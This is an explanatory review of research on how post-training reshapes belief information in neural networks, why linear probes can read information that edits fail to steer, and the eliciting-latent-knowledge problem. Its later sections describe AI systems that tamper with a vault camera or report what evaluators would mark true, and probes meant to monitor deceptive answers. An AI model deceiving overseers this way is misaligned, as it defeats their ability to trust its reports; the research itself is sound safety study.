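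This protection depends on exact ties in reward. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, a difference of 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³. At β = 0.04, it multiplies them by about 12. A grader that marks answers only as right or wrong produces many ties, but a learned reward model may give every answer a slightly different score and so produce none.

### Who chooses among equally good answers?

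The researchers applied several kinds of post-training to the same pretrained transformers. All the numbers below are relative to the pretrained network:

| Training | Visible part decodable | Invisible part decodable | Use in the choice | Share of variance | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored, β = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | mildly rescaled |
| Anchored, β = 0.04 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 | rescaled |
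| Reward without an anchor | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 | rerouted |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.13 | rerouted |

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to copy example answers. Here the demonstrator knew the true class and always named the same one of that class's two tokens, so the best way to imitate it depends only on the class belief. After training, the visible information was 0.98 times as decodable as before, but its effect on the choice had fallen to 0.15. The network's next-token predictions still responded to the twins at 0.56 of their original strength, so the information was available to more than the probe.

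The anchored policy at β = 1 earned almost the same reward as the supervised one (0.691 against 0.693) but kept using the information fully. Under the anchor, the choice between the two correct tokens depended on the model's earlier preferences, whereas in supervised fine-tuning it depended on the demonstrator.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) support this explanation with an experiment in *RL's Razor*. They trained a small network to recognise whether a digit was odd or even, and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. Any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer. Supervised training on arbitrary correct digits caused more forgetting than reward training, but supervised training on the correct labels closest to the network's original predictions caused the least.

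### Training without an anchor

Without an anchor, a policy that always picks A1 scores the same as one that keeps the four-to-one preference. Dymetman describes the objective as flat across all policies that are always correct. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reward training still converges to the correct policy closest to the starting model. They model training as repeatedly filtering out wrong answers and fitting the policy to the rest.

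The small transformers in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* settled on one token for each class, whatever the history, in all 48 unanchored runs of a repeated test in the main world. Twin histories still produced somewhat different probabilities, but the difference was usually too small to change the favoured token.

The researchers trace this to two effects that compete while the model is still learning the task. After each history, the model produces the likelier of two correct tokens more often, so training reinforces that token more often and strengthens the existing preference. But different histories also share features inside the network, so any slight lean towards one token across all of them grows too. In these transformers, the preferences after individual histories grew first, and then the shared lean overtook them. The same token nearly always won when the researchers repeated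 the training from the same pretrained network, but the network's average preference before that training had little to do with which token won.

Even a weak anchor prevented the collapse. With GRPO, a common method of reward training, the anchor began to prevent it at a strength somewhere between β = 0.003 and β = 0.02. Two prominent earlier recipes for language models used 0.04 and 0.001, above and below that range, and most current ones use no anchor.

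### When information disappears

None of the standard runs erased the reward-null information. To find out what would, the researchers trained networks for 50,000 steps, ten times as long as the standard runs, with heavy weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight fades toward zero unless something else in the training counteracts the shrinkage.

Under supervised fine-tuning, the decodability of the invisible part fell to 0.69 of its original level after 10,000 steps, 0.30 after 30,000 and 0.001 after 50,000. An anchored network (β = 0.04) given the same fine-tuning kept 0.64 of the original decodability for the invisible part and 0.99 for the visible part. Each of these long runs used only one pretrained network.

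The researchers conclude that erasure depends on whether the objective requires the distinction. That fits the anchored network, but supervised fine-tuning didn't require the visible part either, and 0.90 of it survived. One possible reason is that recent tokens reveal much of the visible part, so a probe could reconstruct it from traces of those tokens in the activations.

The probes were also linear, so they would have missed information stored in another form. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives an example from small networks that reconstruct their inputs. After training one output to suppress its feature, the researchers continued training only the other 15 outputs. This reduced the strength of the suppressed feature's encoding from 0.2 to 0.0025, but nonlinear information about the feature survived. The encoding didn't weaken at all when the feature was absent from the inputs, so the cause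 was interference with the other tasks. Training can therefore weaken the encoding of a feature it doesn't target.

### When the task belief needs the nuisance belief

A reward can also depend on a distinction indirectly, because a state must retain whatever is needed to update it. Suppose the task variable and the nuisance variable are each 0 or 1, and the observation is their XOR (0 if they match). One agent knows the nuisance variable is 0, and another knows it is 1. Neither knows anything about the task variable, so each action has the same expected reward for both agents.

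If both agents then observe a 0, the first can conclude that the task variable is 0, and the second that it is 1. An agent that had stored only its 50–50 belief about the task could conclude nothing. The nuisance belief is therefore reward-null before the observation, but the agent needs it afterwards to infer the task variable.

The study includes an "entangled" world that mixes the two variables in a similar way. In that world, swapping the nuisance beliefs of twins changes the most likely class one step later in 17% of cases. A transformer doesn't have to store the nuisance belief at each step because it can attend to the earlier tokens, which a recurrent network can't do.

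To see what recurrent networks used, the researchers swapped the nuisance part of the carried state between twins and observed the later predictions. In the entangled world, the networks still used it after every kind of post-training, at 0.75 to 1.13 times the original level. In the main world, where the class belief can update without it, supervised fine-tuning reduced the network's use of the invisible part to 0.01, although a probe could still recover more than half of that part from the same state.

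Recurrent networks kept less of the unneeded information than transformers did, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. A recurrent network uses the same state to decide and to predict, so when post-training lets it drop information for decisions, it tends to lose that information for predictions too. For the same reason, protecting information for one use also protects it for the other. In the weight-decay test, an anchored recurrent network kept the invisible part completely, compared with 0.64 for the transformer.

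### The cost to the next learner

A distinction that has only shrunk may still be hard to use again. The researchers froze each post-trained network and trained a new linear readout to answer questions about the nuisance variable:

| Frozen network | Steps to reach 95% of the attainable reward |
|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 154–244 |
| After anchored training | 233–432 |
| After unanchored training | 943 to more than 2,000 |
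| After supervised fine-tuning | more than 2,000 |

The less nuisance variance a network had kept, the longer the new readout took to learn (rank correlation −0.93). Amplifying a faint signal requires large weights, which take time to train. When the variance had fallen two-hundredfold, a probe could still recover the nuisance belief with an R² of 0.93, but the new readout learned no faster than it did on an untrained network.

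The harmless rescaling in the proof avoids this problem because it adjusts the existing components that read the activations to compensate. A new component starts without that adjustment. Retraining the whole network doesn't always help either. After the weight-decay test, networks needed 934 to 1,143 steps to learn the nuisance task, compared with 429 for a network trained from scratch.

### The same test in Qwen3

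The researchers then tested pretrained language models, first comparing three released Qwen models, with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, with the base versions of those models. They gave each model long sequences from hidden Markov models it had never seen. Post-training changed the R² for decoding the belief state by at most 0.05, but it reduced the effective rank of the later layers, a measure of how many dimensions the activations occupy, by 12 to 19%. On its own, this reduction could be mistaken for a loss of information.

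This comparison provides little evidence about reward-null information in particular, because the released models' training was not designed around these sequences. For a closer test, the researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base sequences from the main world, written with six letters, and based the reward only on the class of the letter the model chose.

Models trained with an anchor first exaggerated their preferences between equally correct letters, then returned to their original preferences. This took up to 1,000 steps at β = 0.3 or above, and between 4,000 and 10,000 steps in the one run that the researchers continued at β = 0.04.

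Without an anchor, the models' log-odds between equally correct letters grew ten- to twentyfold, and no run collapsed onto one letter per class. A tenfold increase turns a preference of four to one into about a million to one. The choice of letter therefore depended more strongly on the nuisance belief than before. Removing the anchor let both kinds of model move away from the reference policy, but only the small transformers stopped using the nuisance information.

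The researchers suggest that training amplified a computation the language models were already doing, but they don't explain why the models changed more easily in that direction. The pretrained network seems to matter. In the entangled world and in Mess3, whether a small transformer sharpened its preferences or partly collapsed depended mainly on which pretrained network it started from. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports something similar for the Olmo 3 language models, where the effect of the same training method on the variety of answers depended on the data used earlier.

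### Post-training on ordinary tasks

In all these experiments, the model makes a single choice that has no effect on what it sees next. The study doesn't cover models that act over many steps, whose actions change which histories they encounter. It also didn't test reward training on natural tasks, where nobody can list the reward-null distinctions in advance. Other studies have measured changes on natural tasks without such a list.

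Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a 1-billion-parameter language model during reward training on school arithmetic. They planted mistakes in its working and trained probes to detect them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 checkpoints, while the model's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. This agrees with the finding that reward training leaves information decodable. However, their first checkpoint was 200 steps into training, and in the small transformers most of the loss of invisible information happened within the first 300 steps.

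Reward training can also make task information easier to decode from a model's internal state. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026), models that take images as input learned to play simple games. Probes of the image encoder stayed about as accurate as before, while probes of the language layers got better at recovering the state of the game.

The evidence on anchors extends to ordinary tasks. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four language models on mathematics and programming, then measured changes in unrelated behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning shifted these measures by an average of 5.0 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for anchored reward training. In two of the models, adding an anchor to supervised fine-tuning reduced the average shift from 4.7 points to 2.3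 at the strongest setting. Supervised fine-tuning alone also reduced the distance between the models' average activations for opposite behaviours, and adding the anchor partly restored it. Rescaling alone can shrink that distance, so the reduction doesn't show that the models had lost the distinction between the behaviours.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) seem to disagree about supervised fine-tuning. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, they found that it "rewrites" the directions in a network associated with repetition and with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, while reward training mostly keeps those directions and changes how the network uses them. But information can survive a change in the directions that encode it. In the small transformers, anchored training at β = 0.04 rotated the reward-null part of the belief by 20 to 77 degrees. A probe fitted to the pretrained network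 then failed, but a newly fitted one recovered the information almost completely.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, also find that results from old and refitted probes change differently during post-training. This difference matters for anyone who wants to monitor a model with a probe. Bangera and Gupta suggest that a probe trained to detect errors in a base model should keep working throughout reward training, but they fitted new probes at each checkpoint. Their steady scores show that the errors remained detectable, but not whether the original probe would still have detected them.

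## Information that a probe can read and the model does not use

The twin histories in the previous section showed, without a probe, that a network's choices can largely stop depending on a belief it still encodes. Nobody knows how to build twin histories for most of what a language model might represent. Researchers therefore often use a probe both to find information and to decide which activations to edit. A probe that is excellent for finding the information can still be useless for deciding what to edit.

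### What a probe's accuracy shows

To fit a linear probe, researchers run a model on many inputs, record its activations at one place in the network, and label each input with the quantity they want to read. The probe predicts the label with a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. If the label is a number, researchers can choose the weights by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the total squared error. The probe's R² is the share of the label's variance that its predictions explain, ideally measured on inputs that weren't used to fit it.

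A high score from a linear probe shows that a weighted sum of the model's activations can predict the label, but the probe may have learned part of that computation during its own training.

An early way to check for this came from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. A probe could do well by recognising each word and memorising its usual part of speech. To see how easily it could memorise, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags:

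| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Both probes did equally well on the real task, but the second did almost as well on meaningless tags. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the meaningless tags. Ranking layers by selectivity can give a different order than ranking them by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

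*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the method's assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on the random tags. If a layer identifies each word clearly, a probe can easily learn any labelling of words from it, so the control score partly measures the layer. A control task must also target the shortcut the probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a given hidden state will succeed. Success depends partly on where in the reasoning the state came from, so one of the paper's controls shuffles the labels only among states from the same position.

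### Information for whom?

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the choice of probe part of the definition of information. For a set *V* of allowed predictors, the usable information that *X* carries about *Y* is

*I_V*(*X* → *Y*) = *H_V*(*Y*) − *H_V*(*Y* | *X*).

The first term is the lowest average prediction error that any predictor in *V* can achieve without seeing *X*, and the second is the lowest after seeing *X*. Error is measured as the negative log-probability of the true *Y*. If *V* contains every possible predictor, the difference between the two terms is the ordinary mutual information. If *V* contains only linear predictors with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, the difference is R² multiplied by the variance of *Y*.

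Suppose a layer stores two random bits, and the label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The bits determine the label, but the best weighted sum of them has an R² of zero. If the next layer computes whether the bits differ and stores the answer, a linear probe can read it perfectly. Computation can't increase the mutual information with the label, but it can make that information usable. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message, which adds no information in Shannon's sense but makes the contents much easier to use.

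A linear probe and a flexible one can recover different information from the same layer, and both results can be correct. But the model's behaviour depends on what the rest of the network uses from that layer, which a probe's score can't show.

### An accurate probe that cannot steer

The transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on the Mess3 process is a good place to test this, because the correct output for every belief is known. In November 2026, *Pretty Linear Liars* compared three ways of finding the belief in its activations, using all 9,840 sequences of one to eight tokens:

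- An ordinary least-squares probe minimises the reading error alone.
- A ridge probe minimises the reading error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. The researchers tried many values of λ and kept the one whose edits worked best.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) ignores the reading error. It looks for directions that change the output correctly when their values are swapped between inputs.

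To test a probe, they chose a new belief and made the smallest change to the activations that would make the probe read it. They then compared the network's next-token probabilities with the ones that the new belief implies. For DAS, the reading error below comes from a linear readout fitted afterwards:

| Method | Reading error | Output error after an edit | Variance of the activations along its directions |
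|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.0001 | 0.21 | 0.00000001 |
| Ridge | 0.004 | 0.002 | 5.1 |
| DAS | 0.003 | 0.002 | 9.7 |

The least-squares probe read the belief about 40 times more accurately than the ridge probe, but edits along the least-squares directions had almost no effect on the output. The network does use the belief, as the ridge edits show, and it could not predict Mess3 well without it. Someone who had tried only the least-squares probe might wrongly conclude that the network encodes the belief without using it.

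Testing the probes on held-out sequences didn't reveal the problem. The least-squares probe was still about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on those sequences, but edits along it still had no effect.

### Why quiet directions attract large weights

The explanation is easiest to see along the activations' principal components, a set of directions in which they vary without being correlated with each other. For *n* inputs, the probe's weight on each direction is

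weight = covariance with the label ÷ (variance + λ/*n*).

Least squares has λ = 0, so a direction that hardly varies can get a huge weight from a tiny covariance. Suppose the label has variance 1 and the activations vary in two directions, of which the network uses only the first:

| Direction | Variance | Covariance with the label | Least-squares weight | Ridge weight (λ/*n* = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
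| Loud | 4 | 1.9 | 0.475 | 0.474 |
| Quiet | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 20 | 0.198 |

The least-squares probe puts almost all of its weight on the quiet direction, although including that direction raises its R² only from 0.90 to 0.94. The smallest edit that raises the probe's reading by 1 moves the activations by 0.05 in the quiet direction and by 0.001 in the loud one. When the label naturally rises by 1, the activations move by an average of 1.9 in the loud direction, so the edit barely changes what the network uses. The smallest edit that raises the ridge probe's reading by 1 moves them by 1.8 in that direction.

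In a limited sample, even a direction unrelated to the label will have a small covariance with it by chance, typically about the product of their standard deviations divided by √*n*. Dividing this covariance by the direction's variance gives a least-squares weight that grows without limit as that variance shrinks. On Mess3, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. Limited sampling can't explain this result, because the data included every sequence up to eight tokens. The researchers leave the source of the covariance open.

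*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) points out that standardising the activations can cause a similar problem. Researchers often rescale every activation to the same variance before fitting a probe. To make an edit, they then convert the weights back by dividing each one by its activation's standard deviation, which inflates the weights on activations that vary little. In one pretrained network, the resulting direction carried no more variance than a random one, so the tiny effect of deleting it did not show whether the network used the information.

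### Birth years and truth

*Pretty Linear Liars* repeats the test in Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. The prompts name a person and continue "was born in 19", so the model's next digit gives the decade. The researchers fitted probes for birth year using data on 8,000 people. They then replaced one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match.

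The average squared error in the decade was 13.7 both with no edit and after edits along the least-squares direction. Ridge edits reduced it to 7.1, and DAS edits to 6.4. This time, testing on new people did reveal the problem with the least-squares probe. Its reading error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's stayed near 0.28.

The ridge probe put little weight on the layer's highest-variance direction, even though the variance along it was about 6,700 times the variance along the ridge direction. Variance alone therefore did not determine the probe's direction. Even with a very strong penalty, ridge regression gives no weight to a direction that has no covariance with the label.

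The researchers needed the edits to choose λ, so these results don't show that ridge regression can be used to infer use from decodability alone. Even with the best directions, about half of the error remained. Some of the birth-year information may lie in other directions or at other token positions, which swapping one number doesn't change.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a related mismatch in a probe for truth. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features. They ranked the features by their alignment with the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

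Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed the answer for 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The contrast was weaker (12.2% against 8.5%) when the features were chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other. Considering how active each feature was, as well as its alignment with the probe, raised the share of changed answers from 6.1% to 17.6%. As with the quiet directions, a large weight means little if the feature it applies to is rarely active.

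### When a penalty hides information

*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* uses probes without a penalty. To show why, it takes an exact copy of a belief state, multiplies the reward-null part by 0.03 and adjusts the readout to compensate. This loses no information, and the least-squares R² stays at 0.954, but the R² with a ridge penalty falls to 0.139.

This also follows from the weight formula. Suppose a direction has a variance of 1 and λ/*n* is 0.01. The ridge probe's prediction is then 1/1.01, or 99%, of the least-squares prediction. Multiplying the direction by 0.03 reduces its variance to 0.0009, and the ridge prediction falls to 0.0009/0.0109, or 8%, of the least-squares prediction. The least-squares predictions stay the same because the weight becomes 33 times as large.

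The two studies' advice seems to conflict because they address different questions. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* examines whether the information is present, so a probe's result should not depend on how small the network has made the relevant direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* examines which direction the network uses, and the weights of an unpenalised probe are a poor guide to that.

A penalty helps a probe find the direction the network uses when that direction varies a lot, as in both tests above. But if the network has shrunk a belief and compensated with larger weights, the direction it uses varies little, and a strong penalty could hide it along with the irrelevant ones. So it is reasonable to test whether information is present with an unpenalised probe, given enough data, and to choose a direction for editing by trying the edits.

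A low ridge score is still informative about how accessible the information is, since new readouts were also slow to learn from shrunken beliefs.

### Edits that fail in pretrained models

Dai and colleagues edited activations in language models that were predicting sequences from hidden Markov models. They took pairs of sequences that implied different beliefs and ran the model on one while inserting activations from the other. They replaced the whole activation vector at one layer and position, replaced only its eight main components, or made the smallest change that would alter the probe's reading. They counted an edit as successful if the model's top prediction became the one implied by the ideal belief for the other sequence.

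In Qwen3-1.7B, all three kinds of edit could steer the predictions. But when the process changed slowly and its symbols were noisy, even replacing the whole vector in the first three layers had no effect, although a probe could read the belief there. This is possibly because later layers can still attend to the original tokens at earlier positions and recompute the original belief. In a further test, the researchers left the current position unchanged and replaced the vectors at the four to six positions before it with those from another sequence. In later layers, this was often enough to transfer that sequence's belief.

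Dai and colleagues also edited the forecast that a simple predictor would make from the last symbol alone. In the slow, noisy process, a probe could read this forecast well, but editing it did almost nothing. In a faster, less noisy process, editing it worked nearly as well as editing the belief. The failed edit in the slow process is better evidence that the model does not use the forecast than most failed edits would be, because the same method worked on other quantities in the same model.

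Dai and colleagues found that a probe could read the ideal belief with a high R² in OLMo-2-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. But every kind of edit they tried, including replacing the whole vector, failed to change the model's behavior as intended. They describe this as decodability without causal use.

Their scoring leaves open another explanation, that OLMo predicts poorly even without edits. After the last layer, the output at a position depends only on the activation vector there, so replacing that vector must give exactly the prediction that OLMo would have made for the other sequence. If even this edit scores badly, OLMo's own predictions for those sequences must usually differ from the ideal ones. The OLMo models were the worst predictors of the families tested, especially on long sequences. The result shows that OLMo doesn't turn the decodable information into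 the right forecasts. It may still use some of that information in a flawed way, or the probe may have computed the belief from traces of recent tokens. Comparing the edited outputs with OLMo's own predictions, instead of the ideal ones, would help to separate these possibilities.

### The gap between belief and action

An agent may also choose an action that is inconsistent with what a probe reads from its internal state. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* measures this in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, over 3,194 decisions in a grid world. The agent must collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it sees the whole grid at every step.

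Besides decoding the agent's beliefs with probes, the researchers infer a value for each state, chosen to explain the actions that the agent actually takes. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best action under the decoded belief, minus the expected value of the action the agent chose:

gap = max over *a′* of E[*g*(next state after *a′*)] − E[*g*(next state after *a*)],

where *g* is the inferred value, *a* is the chosen action and the expectations use the decoded belief.

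Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 0.8 to cell X and 0.2 to cell Y. Going right is worth 2 from X and 0 from Y, while going up is worth 1 from either. Going right therefore has an expected value of 1.6, so an agent that goes up gets 0.6 less in expectation. An agent that knew its cell for certain could achieve an expected value of 1.8, which is 0.2 more than going right.

The study compares an action that the model had to give immediately with the one it gave after reasoning in text:

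| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy (uncertainty) of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

The gap fell by more than 40%, although the decoded belief became less certain. On states held out of the probes' training, their accuracy at identifying the agent's exact cell fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. The researchers conclude that an agent's actions can become more consistent with its beliefs without those beliefs becoming more precise.

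However, a less certain belief can also shrink the gap by itself. If the probe in the example had given each cell a probability of 0.5, going right and going up would both be worth 1. The gap would be zero even though the agent had acted the same way, and the value of knowing the cell would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. The study found the same pattern of a smaller gap and more valuable information. The gap also fell in the decisions where every probe identified the state correctly, but the decoded beliefs became less certain there too.

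Some of the gap before reasoning may also reflect a poor estimate of what the agent values. The researchers fitted these values separately before and after reasoning. The fitted values correctly predicted 29.2% of new actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, while guessing among four actions would get 25%. The probes also read different tokens before and after reasoning. After reasoning, the agent can still attend to the grid in its prompt, so a vague belief at the last few tokens doesn't mean that it has lost track of its position.

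The study also tried to change the agent's actions. When the researchers gave it part of the reasoning from a different decision, it assigned a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 to the action from that decision and at most 0.17 to its original one. Edits to the activations at the last 12 reasoning tokens did much less:

| Edit | Share of cases with the intended action |
|---|---|
| Adding a direction associated with the action | 3.6% |
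| Adding a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replacing a small set of directions | 0% |
| Replacing everything at those tokens | 20.8% |

Even a complete replacement at these tokens usually failed (last row), so the targeted edits could have achieved little. Replacement may have failed because the agent could still attend to the earlier reasoning. The researchers had also chosen this place because a probe there could read how decided the agent was, which is different from which action it favoured. They state that the failed edits don't rule out the agent using the information.

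### Disuse or a poor edit?

A simple way to check whether an edit has removed the intended information is to fit a new probe afterwards, as Jiang did. The main experiments use small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of 1s. Deleting the probe's direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9% on this task and a similar one. New probes still recovered the information almost perfectly in nearly every network, so the small drop in accuracy doesn't show that the networks didn't need the information.

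In the simplest case, a network stores the same bit twice. A probe finds the direction that encodes the first copy, and deleting that direction leaves the second copy intact. If later layers use the second copy, the deletion doesn't affect performance. If they use the first, performance collapses even though the information is still there, so a large drop doesn't show that the deletion removed the information. Jiang found something like this on a bracket-counting task, where deleting one direction reduced accuracy by close to a third while a new probe still read the count perfectly.

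Jiang then deleted directions repeatedly, fitting a new probe each time, until the probe did no better than chance or the total reached 100 of the 128 dimensions. On the same two tasks, nine of the ten combinations of task and network type lost between 78 and 98% of their accuracy above chance. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced that accuracy by less than 4%, so the networks had depended on the information.

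An edit can also fail by changing too much. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) edited the language model BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. They used separately trained probes to check how completely each edit changed the subject's number and how much it disturbed the number of another noun. Methods that did better on one measure tended to do worse on the other, and none was reliable at every layer. The more reliable methods changed BERT's behaviour more, so some of the small effects seen with the less reliable methods were probably due to weak edits. Replacing one number with the other was also more reliable than trying to delete the information.

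A study can guard against this by deciding in advance when an edit counts as a fair test. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines models that mention several candidate answers while reasoning. Its steering experiment failed a check that the researchers had set beforehand, so they drew no conclusion from it. They then replaced the model's whole state at one point. This often changed the candidate it mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, against 0.3% with no edit. This result is more informative because the edit clearly affected the model's reasoning. But the researchers had not decided beforehand how small an effect would count as none, and they don't claim that the final answer is independent of that state.

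The remaining combination in Jiang's experiment was Mamba, a recurrent network, on the odd-or-even task. In one of its four training runs, deleting 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the network still solved the task as well as before. The deletion was at the last of four layers, with only the output step after it, so the answer must have survived there in a form that the linear probes missed. The result is therefore not clear evidence that the network didn't use the answer.

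## Eliciting latent knowledge: the diamond vault example

When the owner of a vault asks an AI system whether the diamond is still there, the owner wants to know about the diamond, but the system may have learned only to predict what a camera will show. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train such a system to report what it knows about events the camera doesn't show.

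### The vault and the reporter

In the diamond vault example, an AI system protects a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery. The system's main component is a predictor, a network that takes in the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. People judge how good some of these predicted videos look, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video the second model scores highly.

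Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and put a screen with a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look perfect, so the system might choose that sequence. More cameras would help, but a good enough search might find a way around those too.

Christiano and colleagues suggest asking the predictor instead. They add a second output, called the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions about the diamond. To get training data, they let a weak AI run the vault, so people can understand everything that happens and label the right answers. The weak AI may even tamper with the camera, as long as it is clumsy enough for people to notice. They hope that a reporter trained on these easy cases will also answer honestly in the hard ones.

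### Two reporters with the same training answers

At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred about the vault into human terms. A human simulator uses only the actions and the video, including the predicted part, to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? | In the training data? |
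|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | yes | yes |
| A theft in plain view | no | no | yes |
| A theft with obvious tampering | no | no | yes |
| A theft behind a perfect false image | no | yes | no |

The two reporters have the same training loss because they differ only in the last row. If a theft fools a labeller even once, the human simulator gets a lower loss than the direct translator, because it copies the labeller's mistake while the direct translator is penalised for answering correctly.

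Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce the human simulator or a different reporter. They want a method that works even in the worst case.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise this worry. They prove that no training strategy whose feedback depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. An agent that gives whatever answer its evaluator would mark as true can earn the same feedback as an honest one. In one of their examples, an AI answers questions about the weather using measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers can check its answers about those three quantities, but they have no measurements of sunshine, so their feedback can't depend on it directly.

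The theorem rules out a guarantee that training will produce an honest agent, but training might still produce one nearly every time, for example if translating is easier for a network to learn than simulating a person. The theorem also doesn't cover strategies that use the network's internal state as well as its answers.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a way to make a model more likely to report what it knows, using behaviour alone. The method trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality, tells the model how good the oversight is each time, and at deployment asks for the answers that an ideal evaluator would want. This might work, but the model has to generalise from the evaluators used in training to an ideal one it has never encountered, and correct feedback during training doesn't determine how it will generalise.

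### When the model's concepts differ from ours

Even a reporter meant to translate needs a rule for turning the predictor's concepts into human ones. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this by supposing that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities. The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net has a variable for each point in space, which gives what is there, but none for the diamond's location.

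Here the translation is simple. The reporter finds the points that contain diamond and checks which of the human's categories they fall in. But suppose a thief grinds the diamond into powder and leaves it on the pedestal. Following the same rule, the reporter finds diamond inside the vault and answers yes, while the owner would surely say the diamond is gone. If the training data contains no powdered diamonds, it can't show which rule the owner wanted.

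Christiano and colleagues call the general problem ontology identification and treat it as a crucial part of eliciting latent knowledge. The problem could be much harder in a real network, which may track patterns of light or quantities that people have no words for. They accept that real networks are messier than Bayes nets, but doubt that this would make honest reporters any easier to train.

### Does the predictor need to know?

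All this assumes that the predictor has something to report. Christiano and colleagues argue that, intuitively, it must "know" about the tampering, since otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera will show afterwards. The argument is convincing up to the moment of the tampering. The camera will show an empty pedestal if a thief simply takes the diamond, but a picture of a diamond if the thief puts up a screen first, so a good predictor has to tell these plans apart. But once the screen is up, the video no longer depends on whether the thief manages to open the glass case.

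Suppose the camera shows a diamond every morning, and nothing the system does later could reveal that an image was false. The chance that the diamond is gone is 1% after a quiet night and 60% after a night with a brief power cut. The last column below is for a scale that we will add shortly.

| Last night | Chance that the diamond is there | Chance that the camera shows a diamond, whatever the system does | Chance that a scale reads "heavy" |
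|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.99 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Power cut | 0.40 | 1 | 0.44 |

If the camera is the only source of observations, both histories lead to the same predictions under every future action, so the predictor can merge them without losing accuracy. The same is true of any hidden states that no observation can distinguish. If the two kinds of night are equally common, even an honest reporter that reads the merged state can only report a 0.70 probability that the diamond is there, whichever kind of night it was.

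Now suppose that someone occasionally weighs the pedestal. The scale reads "heavy" 95% of the time if the diamond is there, and 10% of the time if it isn't, because thieves sometimes leave a weight in its place. If *p* is the chance that the diamond is there, the chance of a heavy reading is

0.95*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.85*p*.

The histories now lead to different futures. A predictor that treated them as the same would have to forecast 0.69 for both, and would lose an average of 0.24 bits per weighing compared with the correct forecasts. A perfect predictor therefore has to distinguish them, and anyone who reads its forecast for the scale can work out *p*.

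How strongly training favours the distinction depends on how often anyone uses the scale. If the training data contains one weighing per thousand nights, merging the histories increases the loss by only 0.00024 bits per night. A network of limited size might reduce its loss more by predicting the flicker of the lights.

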